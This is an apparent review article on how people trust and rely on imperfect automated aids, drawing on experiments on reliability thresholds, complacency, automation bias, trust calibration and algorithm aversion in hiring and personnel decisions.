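Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that imperfect aids start to do more harm than good when their reliability falls below about 70%. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an aid and people working alone, and scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or hurt. A line fitted to these scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval: 63% to 77%).

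Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of a simple score. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated a threshold of 65%, with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%. All the negative effects came from two studies by one research group, including the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, they could not have estimated a threshold. In another study, an aid that was right only 67% of the time greatly improved people's performance in a visual search.

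Reliability also depends on which cases researchers count. Rein and colleagues asked whether the 70% threshold could help them judge Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close. The software's reliability was above the threshold when they counted a large number of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below it when they counted none of these pairs. If events are rare, even the alarm with a cut wire meets the threshold, because it is correctly silent in most cases.

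More recently, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) tested 36 students who sorted shapes into two categories. On average, they were no faster with an aid that was right 82% of the time than with no aid, and slightly slower with one that was right 50% of the time. The second aid was no better than chance, so the slowdown suggests that even useless advice takes effort to ignore. This supports the idea that a poor aid can be worse than none, but the experiment did not test where the threshold lies. The 70% figure is best treated as a rough guide, since the threshold also depends on how well people do alone and how much attention the aid takes.

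### How much of a good aid's benefit do people get?

People may get only part of the benefit of an aid even when it is well over 70% reliable. In three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid with a d′ of 3, which was right 93% of the time, gave its answer before each image appeared.

If a person and an aid make independent errors, their best possible combined sensitivity (d′) is √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid²). A person with a d′ of 2 who works with an aid with a d′ of 3 could therefore reach √(4 + 9), or about 3.6. To do so, the person would need to know how strong the aid's evidence was in each case and weigh it correctly against their own.

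The aid raised participants' d′ by an average of 0.54, but the best possible strategy would have raised it by another 1.00. They therefore got only about a third of the possible benefit. Bartlett and McCarley compared them with seven strategies:

| Strategy | How much higher its predicted d′ was than participants' |
|---|---|
| Weigh both sets of evidence by their quality | 1.00 |
| Weigh both sets of evidence equally | 0.92 |
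| Adjust one's own criterion by the best amount after each answer from the aid | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | 0.46 |
| Always follow whichever is better, the person or the aid | 0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | −0.27 |

Most participants would have done better to copy the aid every time. Their results were closest to what they would have achieved by following it in 93% of disagreements, but their pattern of answers did not fit that strategy. They seem to have moved their own criterion towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. The results fitted about equally well with each person following the aid in a fixed share of disagreements. Bartlett and McCarley thought this less plausible because that share would have had to range almost evenly from none to all across participants.

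In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number indicating how strong its evidence was, but this helped participants no more than an answer alone. Spain and Bliss's students did respond to the confidence level shown by the aid, perhaps because "75%" is easier to interpret than a rating such as "2.14" on a scale the researchers did not fully explain.

People seem to find it easier to combine their judgments with another person's than with an automated aid's. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people used their combined information much more efficiently than people working with an aid, even when the aid had a d′ of 3.

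## Why does trust often fail to match performance, and does feedback help?

People can misuse a fairly good machine when they stop watching for its failures, or disuse it when they refuse its help even though it performs better than they do. Researchers have produced both mistakes in the laboratory, sometimes with the same task and nearly the same aid. The machine's reliability often mattered less than how busy people were and when they saw its answer.

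### Missing failures while busy with other work

In this field, complacency means watching a machine too little because it seems to be working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching a machine's failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges.

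*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure used with 24 adults. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a malfunction pushed the pointer on one of four gauges away from its normal position. When the monitor detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When the monitor missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the operator had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

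For one group, the monitor's reliability never changed. For half of these people, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every ten-minute block, and for the other half it caught 9 (56.25%). For another group, the monitor's reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both groups.

Operators with the alternating monitor soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the constant monitor caught far fewer. The gap was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block. When the experimenters switched the monitor off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

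The constant monitor's reliability made no significant difference to how well operators caught the malfunctions it missed. Operators did about as poorly when it missed seven every ten minutes as when it missed two. Complacency therefore can't arise only when a machine is so good that watching it seems pointless.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constancy from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first meet it, and the view hardens if they keep meeting it in the same way. A monitor that changes every ten minutes gives them a reason to keep looking. The display may also have helped mistaken views persist. If nobody noticed a malfunction, the program reset the gauge after ten seconds and the green light stayed on throughout, so an operator who was not looking would have had little sign that the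 monitor had missed anything.

The effect appeared only when people had other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated monitor was. This makes sense, since watching the gauges didn't take them away from other work.

The experimenters told the operators to focus on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automated, but also said that the monitor was imperfect and needed supervision. The groups did not differ significantly on the other tasks, so any attention the constant group shifted away from the monitor brought no measurable gain. The experiment did not show that this group trusted the monitor more, because "complacency" here is an explanation of what people missed, not a rating they gave.

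An attentive operator can improve detection as much as a better monitor can. If the monitor catches 9 of 16 malfunctions and the operator catches 80% of the other seven, together they catch about 91%. If the monitor catches 14 and the operator catches only a quarter of the other two, the total is still about 91%.

Making a monitor less reliable every other ten minutes is not a practical way to keep people alert. Handing the task back to the operator now and then is more practical, and Parasuraman and colleagues tried this with another 24 adults. The participants did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten minutes, and then took it back, four times in all. They were no worse at the task after taking it back. While a task was automated, the software made occasional slips, such as letting a target drift, and participants later reported between 25% and 50% of these,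 depending on the task. Each version had only six people, and nobody compared these figures with those for a task that stayed automated, so it is unclear whether handing a task back makes people watch the machine more closely.

### Getting the answer before or after deciding

People can also go wrong by accepting a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence themselves. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka named this automation bias. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not report it.

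Dzindolet and colleagues illustrate the danger with the crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a radio beacon ahead of them, and the flight computer listed the beacons that matched. The crew picked the first on the list, which was at Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon hit a mountain. In another example, pilots who received a poor route plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

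The army report by Dzindolet and colleagues compares two versions of the task in which students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier. In one version, students saw the contrast detector's answer before giving their own. They knew whether the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. They answered wrongly 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. The researchers concluded that students were more likely to follow the detector when it was wrong (misuse) than to reject it when it was right (disuse), however reliable it was.

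In the other version, described earlier, students answered before seeing the detector's answer and later chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them money on ten random trials. This time they relied on the detector too little. In one of these studies, 67% chose their own answers even after learning that the detector had made half as many errors as they had. In another, the figure was 81%, as mentioned earlier.

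The contrast suggests that an answer seen early takes the place of some of a person's own thinking, while an answer seen late has to compete with a decision already made. But the evidence for misuse is weaker than it looks. Anyone who gives a good aid any weight will make more errors when it is wrong, so 0.27 against 0.13 does not show that students gave it too much. It also matters how often each situation comes up. The researchers calculated the two probabilities from students' answers and confidence ratings combined, but treating them as ordinary error rates gives a rough count for 200 photographs:

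| Aid's reliability | Errors when the aid was right | Errors when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 of 120 | 22 of 80 |
| 75% | 20 of 150 | 14 of 50 |
| 90% | 23 of 180 | 5 of 20 |

With the 90% aid, students would have made over four times as many errors by rejecting correct advice as they made by following wrong advice. By this count, their main problem was disuse, or relying on the aid too little, even though they saw its answer first.

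The evidence for disuse has a different weakness. Students gave up very little money by choosing to be paid for their own answers. At 50 cents per correct answer, a student who was right 80% of the time could expect $4.00 from ten trials, compared with $4.50 from a detector that was right 90% of the time. Many people might give up 50 cents in cafeteria coupons to be paid for their own work. The two versions also measured different things, since one recorded the aid's influence on each answer and the other recorded a single choice at the end. An experiment that changed only the order of the answers would better test whether order matters.

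### Errors that seem too easy to make

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) used the same kind of photographs to study how students' trust changed. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given an explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, including when it did not deserve their trust.

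Some errors lower trust more than others. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with the help of an aid, and varied whether it failed on targets that were easy or hard for people to find. Errors on easy targets lowered trust more. They also made people disagree with the aid more often on hard targets, where people most needed help.

People would be right to react this way if the aid were a human colleague. Suppose good searchers miss 1% of easy targets and 20% of hard ones, while bad searchers miss 20% of easy targets and 40% of hard ones. If a new colleague is equally likely to be good or bad, missing a hard target raises the probability that they are bad from 50% to 67%, whereas missing an easy one raises it to 95%.

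The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux argue that people judge an AI's ability by what humans find easy or hard. This may mislead them, because what is easy for a person need not be easy for software. If a detector misses 10% of targets of every kind, missing one that people find easy is no worse a sign of its ability than missing one they find hard.

Errors on easy cases are also the ones people can notice without help. An operator who can plainly see a soldier knows that the detector is wrong to report none. If the soldier is barely visible, the operator cannot tell whether the detector is right and may not count the case against it. Someone who never learns the correct answers will therefore judge a machine largely by its mistakes on easy cases.

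An explanation could help if it told people when to expect errors. If students know that a detector mistakes certain shadows for soldiers, they can check photographs with such shadows and accept its answers on the rest. But an explanation can also work as an excuse, by making errors seem less serious without helping anyone spot the next one. The students' trust rose even in poor aids, so the explanation seems to have worked at least partly as an excuse.

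### When reliability changes

A monitor can get worse as its sensors age, or better after an update. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) tested whether people notice these changes. Its 80 online participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. They answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants received no feedback on whether their answers were correct.

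Trust stayed level in both groups, even though there is a large difference between an aid that is always right and one that is right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than guessing. Dependence, measured as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer, rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the group whose aid improved and fell by about 3 points per block in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Final accuracy clearly rose and fell with the aid's reliability.

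Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. They may be right, but the same results could arise if people learned nothing about the aid. Suppose someone working alone is right 80% of the time. When they disagree with the aid, they switch to its answer in 30% of the cases where they were right and 50% of the cases where they were wrong, because they tend to feel less sure when they are wrong. Suppose also that these habits never change.

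| In 100 trials | Aid right half the time | Aid always right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the person was right | 40 | 0 |
| Disagreements in which the person was wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Switches to the aid's answer | 17 | 10 |
| Share of disagreements with a switch | 34% | 50% |
| Correct final answers | 73 | 90 |

The rate at which people switch to the aid's answer rises by 16 points only because a better aid disagrees with them mainly when they are wrong. Accuracy rises because the advice is better. To show that people adapt to an aid, researchers would need to compare how often people switch with a good aid and with a bad one in equally uncertain cases.

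In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) found that trust again stayed level in a similar experiment, even though the 80 new participants learned the correct answer after every trial. They had expected this feedback to make trust follow reliability, because participants in the earlier experiment never found out who was right. The group that started with the perfect aid trusted its aid more than the other group did throughout, even at the end, when its aid was no better than chance and the other group's was perfect.

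This suggests that first impressions can last through hundreds of results. However, the reported statistics imply that the analysis counted each person's blocks as separate observations, which would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it was. People also answered the same trust question 30 times, and some may have left the slider in place out of habit.

The effect of the feedback itself is hard to determine. Trust fell in both groups in an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, which gave no feedback, so Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback kept trust stable. But trust also stayed level in their own experiment without feedback. None of the three experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so differences between their results could have other causes.

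Feedback does seem to help people judge a machine whose reliability does not change. In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, people learned the result of every trial, and those with more reliable aids ended up trusting them more. Learning how good an aid is may be easier than noticing that it has become worse. By the fourth block of a declining series, a person has seen 150 trials with an aid that was right 90% of the time on average, and may treat the new errors as bad luck.

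### Comparing 70% with 90% reliability

Two recent studies reached different results when they compared aids that were 70% and 90% reliable. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) asked students to decide whether a school should close because of snow. The school was supposed to close if at least six inches fell. In the first experiment, 208 students each made 20 decisions using forecasts from two fictional services. Following the forecast led to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. After each decision, students saw how much snow had fallen.

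After each set of ten decisions, students with the better forecasts trusted them more, by about a third of a point on a six-point scale. They also followed the forecasts more often and made more correct decisions. Both groups estimated fairly well how often the forecasts had failed. On average, students with the 70% forecasts estimated an error rate of 32%, and those with the 90% forecasts estimated 16%. So a few trials with clear outcomes can teach people roughly how reliable a system is.

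Students followed forecasts that were right 70% of the time almost as often as forecasts that were right 90% of the time, about 85% versus about 90% of the time. Short holds that dependence should be proportional to reliability, and so concludes that students depended too much on the less reliable forecasts. But making dependence proportional to reliability would lead to worse decisions. Someone who followed a random 70% of the less reliable forecasts and did the opposite of the rest would be right 58% of the time. Following 85% of them would raise that to 64%, and following all of them would raise it to 70%. Unless students could tell which forecasts were wrong, they followed both kinds too little.

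Students did have some idea of which forecasts were risky. They trusted a forecast more, and followed it more often, the further it was from the six-inch limit. This was sensible, because an error of an inch or two can lead to the wrong decision when the forecast is six inches, but not when it is one inch. All the misleading forecasts were close to the limit. Even so, students with the 90% forecasts were right less often than the forecasts were.

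The US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), compared the same two reliability levels in a busier setting and found no such effect. Seventeen army aviators handled four flight-related tasks at once. They could automate any task at any time, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. They used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Their scores on the Checklist for Trust, which they filled in after each five-minute trial, did not predict how much they used the automation.

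The aviators' use of automation depended more on the work. They were more likely to automate tracking and fuel management, which need constant attention, than communications or gauge monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. Their scores were about one point higher for every extra 10% of the time they used the automation, though they did not report a lower workload. Since they chose when to use it, other differences between trials may explain part of the difference in scores.

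With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. The aviators may also have had trouble noticing the difference, because they had only five minutes and three other tasks, whereas the students could count a forecaster's mistakes. Still, the result suggests that experiments in which people do one thing at a time may not show how people behave under pressure. They may use whatever help is available and judge its quality later or not at all.

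### Information that raises trust without improving decisions

Telling people how reliable a machine is seems like the simplest remedy, and it can help. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which publicising an alarm's reliability made people less likely to ignore it after false alarms. Knowing a machine's overall reliability does not reveal which answers are wrong, though it can help someone choose between always following an aid and always ignoring it. Even then, most of the students who saw the final error counts in the soldier task preferred their own answers. Ventura and colleagues cite studies in which the accuracy people saw for themselves influenced them more than the accuracy they were told about.

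For one of the two services, Short showed students some of the evidence behind each forecast: symbols for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map with the storm's position and the wind direction. This raised their trust by about 0.4 points out of 6 during the trials, but not at the end. It also made their decisions slightly less accurate. The two services were equally accurate, but 78% of students preferred the forecasts with the extra information and 55% thought they were more accurate.

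In this experiment, the symbols always supported the forecast, even when it was wrong, so students could not use them to spot errors. The symbols could only make the forecast seem better supported or give students a reason to second-guess it at the wrong moment. Real weather forecasts can also be wrong when the evidence supports them, because the best reading of the evidence is sometimes mistaken. But showing people a machine's evidence should help more when the evidence sometimes contradicts the machine.

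Warnings about a system's limits have had a small and uneven effect. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, some people received only basic information about the AI, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. A fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer even though the lesion was the same. None of the sets of examples made much difference to calibration. The warning made a difference compared with basic information, but only for ratings of individual cases and only on some of the six benchmarks.

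Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because people never saw the correct diagnoses. Ventura and colleagues emphasize the cases more than the introductions, because the set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the introductions explained about 3%. But part of that 31% arises because the researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance, which differed from set to set. If everyone had rated every case at 70, those who saw an AI that was right 70% of the time would have seemed well calibrated and the rest would not. The set explained only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which is a better measure of how much people noticed the differences in performance.

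### Prompts at the moment of choice

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tried a system that warns people only when they seem to trust it too much. They defined over-trust as believing that the machine is better than oneself at a task when it is worse. The system infers over-trust from people's choices, since it cannot observe their beliefs. If someone keeps handing over a task that they would do better by hand, it shows a prompt.

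The researchers tested this with an online drone simulator. Participants inspected a series of road sections for potholes, and for each one they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six sections a thunderstorm began, and its reliability fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen always showed the current reliability. People who examined the pictures themselves were right more than 80% of the time in either weather.

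During the storm, four groups received a prompt if they chose automatic inspection and had also chosen it in at least one of the two previous sections. The prompt was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone, or a message reading "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no prompts. The storm figures below cover the six sections in which prompts could appear.

| Prompt | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in storm |
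|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without prompts, people hardly changed their behaviour, despite the thunder, the poor visibility and an indicator showing that reliability had fallen sharply. Okamura and Yamada contrast this with earlier work in which continuously updated information about a system's confidence did improve calibration. Their participants may have seen the indicator without understanding what it meant for their next choice. The written message was the only prompt that referred to that choice, and the only one that led to significantly more manual inspection than no prompt.

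The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, although people who saw the written message were significantly better at telling damaged roads from undamaged ones. The gain in accuracy is about what the extra manual inspection should produce. If people are right 86% of the time by hand and the drone is right 50% of the time, inspecting 22% of sections by hand should give 58% correct answers, and inspecting 63% by hand should give 73%. With 18 to 29 people in each group and six sections per person, the experiment was probably too small to confirm a real improvement.

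Prompts like these change dependence directly, and may not change trust at all. The researchers did not ask participants how much they trusted the drone, and someone can obey a message without revising their opinion of the machine. Some participants may also have had good reasons to keep using automatic inspection, since they had a time limit and it was expected to take about ten seconds, compared with fifteen by hand. A person who knowingly gave up some accuracy to finish on time was not over-trusting the drone by the researchers' definition, but the system would still have prompted them, because it responds only to what people choose.

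If a system detects that its accuracy on a yes-or-no question has fallen to 50%, it could also stop giving answers. A prompt is more useful when the machine is still worth using for some people or purposes, because the choice should then remain with the user. Okamura and Yamada designed their method to detect under-trust as well, by noticing when people insist on doing by hand what the machine would do better, but this experiment did not test that. To detect either over-trust or under-trust, the system needs to estimate how often it and the person would each be right. For potholes, a trial run on roads that someone has already inspected could provide both figures. Without known answers, the system would have no sound basis for deciding whom to warn.

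## Why are decisions about people judged differently from alarms?

An operator soon learns that an alarm missed an overheating reactor, but a manager seldom learns that screening software turned away an applicant who would have done the job well. The goal is also less clear in hiring. Everyone at the plant agrees on what overheating is, but a good employee may be one who sells a lot, stays for years or makes other people's work easier, and the employer may also want the selection to be fair. The results of a hire take months to appear, and they depend partly on how the manager trains and treats the new employee.

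Suppose software picks 20 of 100 applicants, a manager hires all 20, and a year later 15 of them are doing well. The manager knows only the numbers in the first row of this table. The other two rows show two possibilities for the 80 applicants the software rejected.

| | Did well, or would have | Did badly, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Hired (20) | 15 | 5 |
| Rejected (80), if good applicants are rare | 5 | 75 |
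| Rejected (80), if good applicants are common | 60 | 20 |

If only 20 of the 100 applicants are good, the software judged 90 applicants correctly. It found 15 of the good ones, while random selection would have found about four. If 75 are good, the software judged only 35 applicants correctly, and random selection would have found about as many good ones. Accuracy is an unfair test in this second case, because even a perfect list for 20 jobs would leave out 55 good applicants and score 45%.

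The employer could tell the two cases apart by hiring ten rejected applicants at random. On average, fewer than one of them would do well in the first case, and seven or eight in the second. Few employers would want to run that test, since they would expect to pay for some bad hires.

Human recruiters also don't find out how the applicants they rejected would have done. Missing feedback therefore can't explain why anyone would prefer a human to a machine, but it does explain how a preference for either could last for years uncorrected.

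People who cannot see the results of a decision may instead judge how it was made. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) studies personnel decisions for this reason, and lists three things that people look for in a fair procedure: consistency, accurate information and freedom from personal bias. A machine seems able to offer consistency and freedom from personal bias, yet people often prefer a human. Psychologists have several explanations for this preference.

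### Tasks that seem to need human skill

People may think some tasks need abilities that only humans have. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Min Kyung Lee, 2018) tested this with 228 people in the United States. Each read about one decision at work, made by either a manager or an algorithm acting without human involvement. Two of the decisions seemed mechanical: assigning a factory worker to check a machine part, and calling a café worker in for a shift. The other two seemed to need human skill: choosing engineers to interview from their CVs, and evaluating a call-centre worker from recordings. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how far they trusted the manager or algorithm to make good decisions.

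| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling a shift | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing whom to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating performance | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The differences between manager and algorithm were not statistically significant for the mechanical decisions but were large for the other two. Lee had expected people to find the algorithm fairer for these two, because a manager's prejudices could affect them more, but people found it less fair. Participants said that the manager had the authority and experience to choose, while the algorithm would look for keywords and miss whatever it couldn't measure.

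All four decisions affected a worker, so affecting a person is not enough to make people distrust an algorithm. But the decisions differed in how easily they could be checked, as well as in the skill they seemed to need. Someone at the factory will soon know whether the part was worn, and people at the café will soon see whether it is busy, but it is harder to find out whether the algorithm picked the best engineers. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people doubted the algorithm because the task seemed to need human skill or because its answer was hard to check. It also had fewer than 30 people, on average, for each combination of decision and decision-maker, and it took place in 2016, when few people had seen software hold a conversation.

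A similar explanation is that people distrust algorithms when a task seems subjective. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann explain in *Let the Machine Decide* that people think humans and machines share logic, but that only humans have intuition and emotion. People therefore expect machines to be worse at any task they themselves approach with intuition. The team tested this in 2019 with four Facebook advertisements, which offered dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm (Boston University, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*). People were more likely to click on the dating advertisement when the advice came from a person, but the source made no difference for financial advice.

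A click on an advertisement shows interest but not necessarily trust. However, people who click don't know they are in an experiment, so they have no reason to give the answer a researcher might want. The team also found that people trusted and used algorithms more when a task's description emphasised the need for quantitative analysis. An employer could probably raise trust in software that assesses job applicants the same way, by presenting selection as a matter of measurable skills, without making the software any more accurate.

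### Moral decisions and individual circumstances

Some decisions about people also seem to require a conscience. Bigman and Gray reported in 2018 that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, and *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) attributes this to a belief that machines are "mindless". On this view, a lack of skill isn't the main problem. A manager who has to choose which of two employees to dismiss can understand what losing the job would mean to each of them. A program can rank the two correctly without understanding this, and some people may think it therefore shouldn't make the decision.

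Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) instead proposed that patients resist medical AI because they think their own case is unlike other people's and expect a machine to treat them as an average. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite this work alongside an older finding that people prefer doctors who make decisions without consulting an algorithm. That preference is harder to explain this way, because the doctor can still consider the patient's individual circumstances. Perhaps patients see a doctor who needs help as less competent.

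The main dispute about both explanations is whether people would still refuse a machine they knew was better. Schaap and Bosse note that the original studies suggest they would, but argue that some experiments favour the human by giving participants little information about the algorithm's accuracy, or unequal information about the human and the algorithm. In 2020, Pezzo and Beckstead raised a similar objection to the medical work, arguing that patients prefer AI to a human provider as long as the AI is better.

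In three experiments with 841 people, Schaap and Bosse had participants compare human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic choices. They varied how good the outcome would be and how much control participants would keep. They found little general aversion to algorithms. Participants cared about both the benefits and their own control, but weighed them differently for financial and romantic choices.

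If people accept an algorithm once they know it gives better results, they may resist one in hiring because they can't know whether it does. An experimenter can tell participants how good each option is, but a manager who buys software to screen applicants has to rely on the seller's figures or on a record that leaves out everyone the software rejected.

### Being reduced to a number

Newman and colleagues argue that people find algorithms unfair because they expect an algorithm to turn a person into numbers and lose whatever doesn't fit. They call this reductionism and divide it into two steps. First, the algorithm leaves out qualities that are hard to count, such as leadership (quantification). Then it assesses each remaining fact in isolation (decontextualisation). For example, it might mark an employee down for low sales without taking into account that they spent half the year training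 new colleagues.

In their first experiment, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen whom. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of the managers' decision 4.92 on average and the algorithm's 4.21. The gap did not differ significantly between promotions and layoffs. Participants thought that managers and the algorithm gave equal weight to countable things such as hours worked, but that the algorithm gave less weight to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53, against 5.43 for managers). They also thought that the algorithm considered more factors in total (about seven and a half, against six for managers), so they did not see it as worse in every respect.

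The largest experiment involved 1,654 employees of a private university, who knew that changes to personnel practices were coming. They read about a new process for deciding raises, pay cuts, promotions and layoffs. The researchers varied whether a human resources team or an algorithm would make the decisions, and whether the decisions would emphasise numbers, such as project completion rates, or qualities, such as leadership.

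| What the employees read | Average fairness (1–7) |
|---|---|
| A human team decides | 3.52 |
| An algorithm decides | 3.35 |
| The process emphasises qualities | 3.58 |
| The process emphasises numbers | 3.30 |

An emphasis on numbers lowered fairness ratings by 0.28 points, whether a team or an algorithm used them. Having an algorithm decide lowered them by 0.17. So part of what people dislike about algorithms is a reliance on numbers that humans can adopt too. The effect of having an algorithm decide was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), compared with about half in the first experiment. People with a real job at stake may focus more on how a process would affect their pay than on who or what runs it, although only about 16% of the employees the researchers contacted responded.

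Describing the algorithm's information in detail did not remove the gap. In another experiment, 197 students read about a performance review based on sales figures, customer surveys and a video in which employees explained their year. The material was the same whether a manager or an algorithm did the review, but students rated the fairness of the process at 4.35 for the manager and 3.87 for the algorithm. They expected the algorithm to reduce them to a number and to miss how the facts fitted together. These expectations may well be out of date, since current AI systems can summarise a video and connect it to a sales record. Newman and colleagues studied what people believe, so they leave open whether algorithms can do this.

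### Capability and personalisation

These explanations overlap, and one meta-analysis reduces them to two conditions. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task needs no personalisation (attention to the individual case).

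When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval: 0.17 to 0.37). When either did not hold, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations (0.37 to 0.63). If ratings follow a bell curve, a preference of 0.50 means someone rating a human would give a higher score than someone rating an AI about 64% of the time. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task where people favour AI, and job interviews as one where they resist it.

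The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports the four combinations separately. These figures exclude eight outliers, and positive numbers mean people preferred AI.

| | Little need for personalisation | Strong need for personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People disliked AI about as much for impersonal tasks it seemed bad at as for personal ones, so they do not need a social reason to prefer a human. But they also preferred humans for personal tasks even when AI seemed more capable, so a better machine may not be enough to persuade job applicants to accept it. This second result is less certain because it comes from only 14 samples, compared with 35 to 53 for each of the others.

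The researchers also classified tasks by how much they involve emotion. When AI seemed more capable, people did not clearly prefer either humans or AI for emotional tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that emotion itself puts people off AI, and it suggests that they want a human's attention to their own case.

Preference for AI was stronger when the AI was a physical robot rather than an algorithm, when studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and when each person rated only a human or only an AI. It was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, while aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. These country comparisons are weak evidence about causes because the countries differ in many other ways.

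One limitation of the main result is that the ratings for the two conditions, how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personalisation the task needed, came from a separate group of coders rather than the people whose preferences the studies measured, as MIT Sloan explains. The coders may have rated AI as less capable at some tasks because they knew that people dislike using it for those tasks. The studies also date from 2022 or earlier, so they mostly predate the spread of AI chatbots. More recent studies of consumers have found less aversion to AI, particularly when people judge how competent it is.

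### Using a system, being judged by it and watching from outside

People have different things to lose when software assesses job applicants. A manager who uses the software can overrule it and mostly risks a bad hire. An applicant can do little about the decision and may miss out on a job. A newspaper reader who hears about the software loses nothing, but may still form an opinion of the company.

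*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 365 effect sizes from 53 studies of personnel decisions, with 24,578 participants. People rated algorithms lower than humans on justice, fairness, trust and trustworthiness. They were also less attracted to organisations that used algorithms and less inclined to apply to them.

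On average, people reacted less favourably when an algorithm made the decision, with a correlation of −0.13, or −0.20 for trust alone. With groups of equal size, −0.13 is a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effects varied a lot. If they follow a bell curve with the spread the researchers estimated, more than a quarter of them favour the algorithm.

Reactions depended on how much of the decision people left to the machine.

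| Situation | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The algorithm decides alone | −0.16 |
| The algorithm supports a human decision | −0.04 |
| People receive the algorithm's decision | −0.14 |
| People work with the algorithm | −0.04 |

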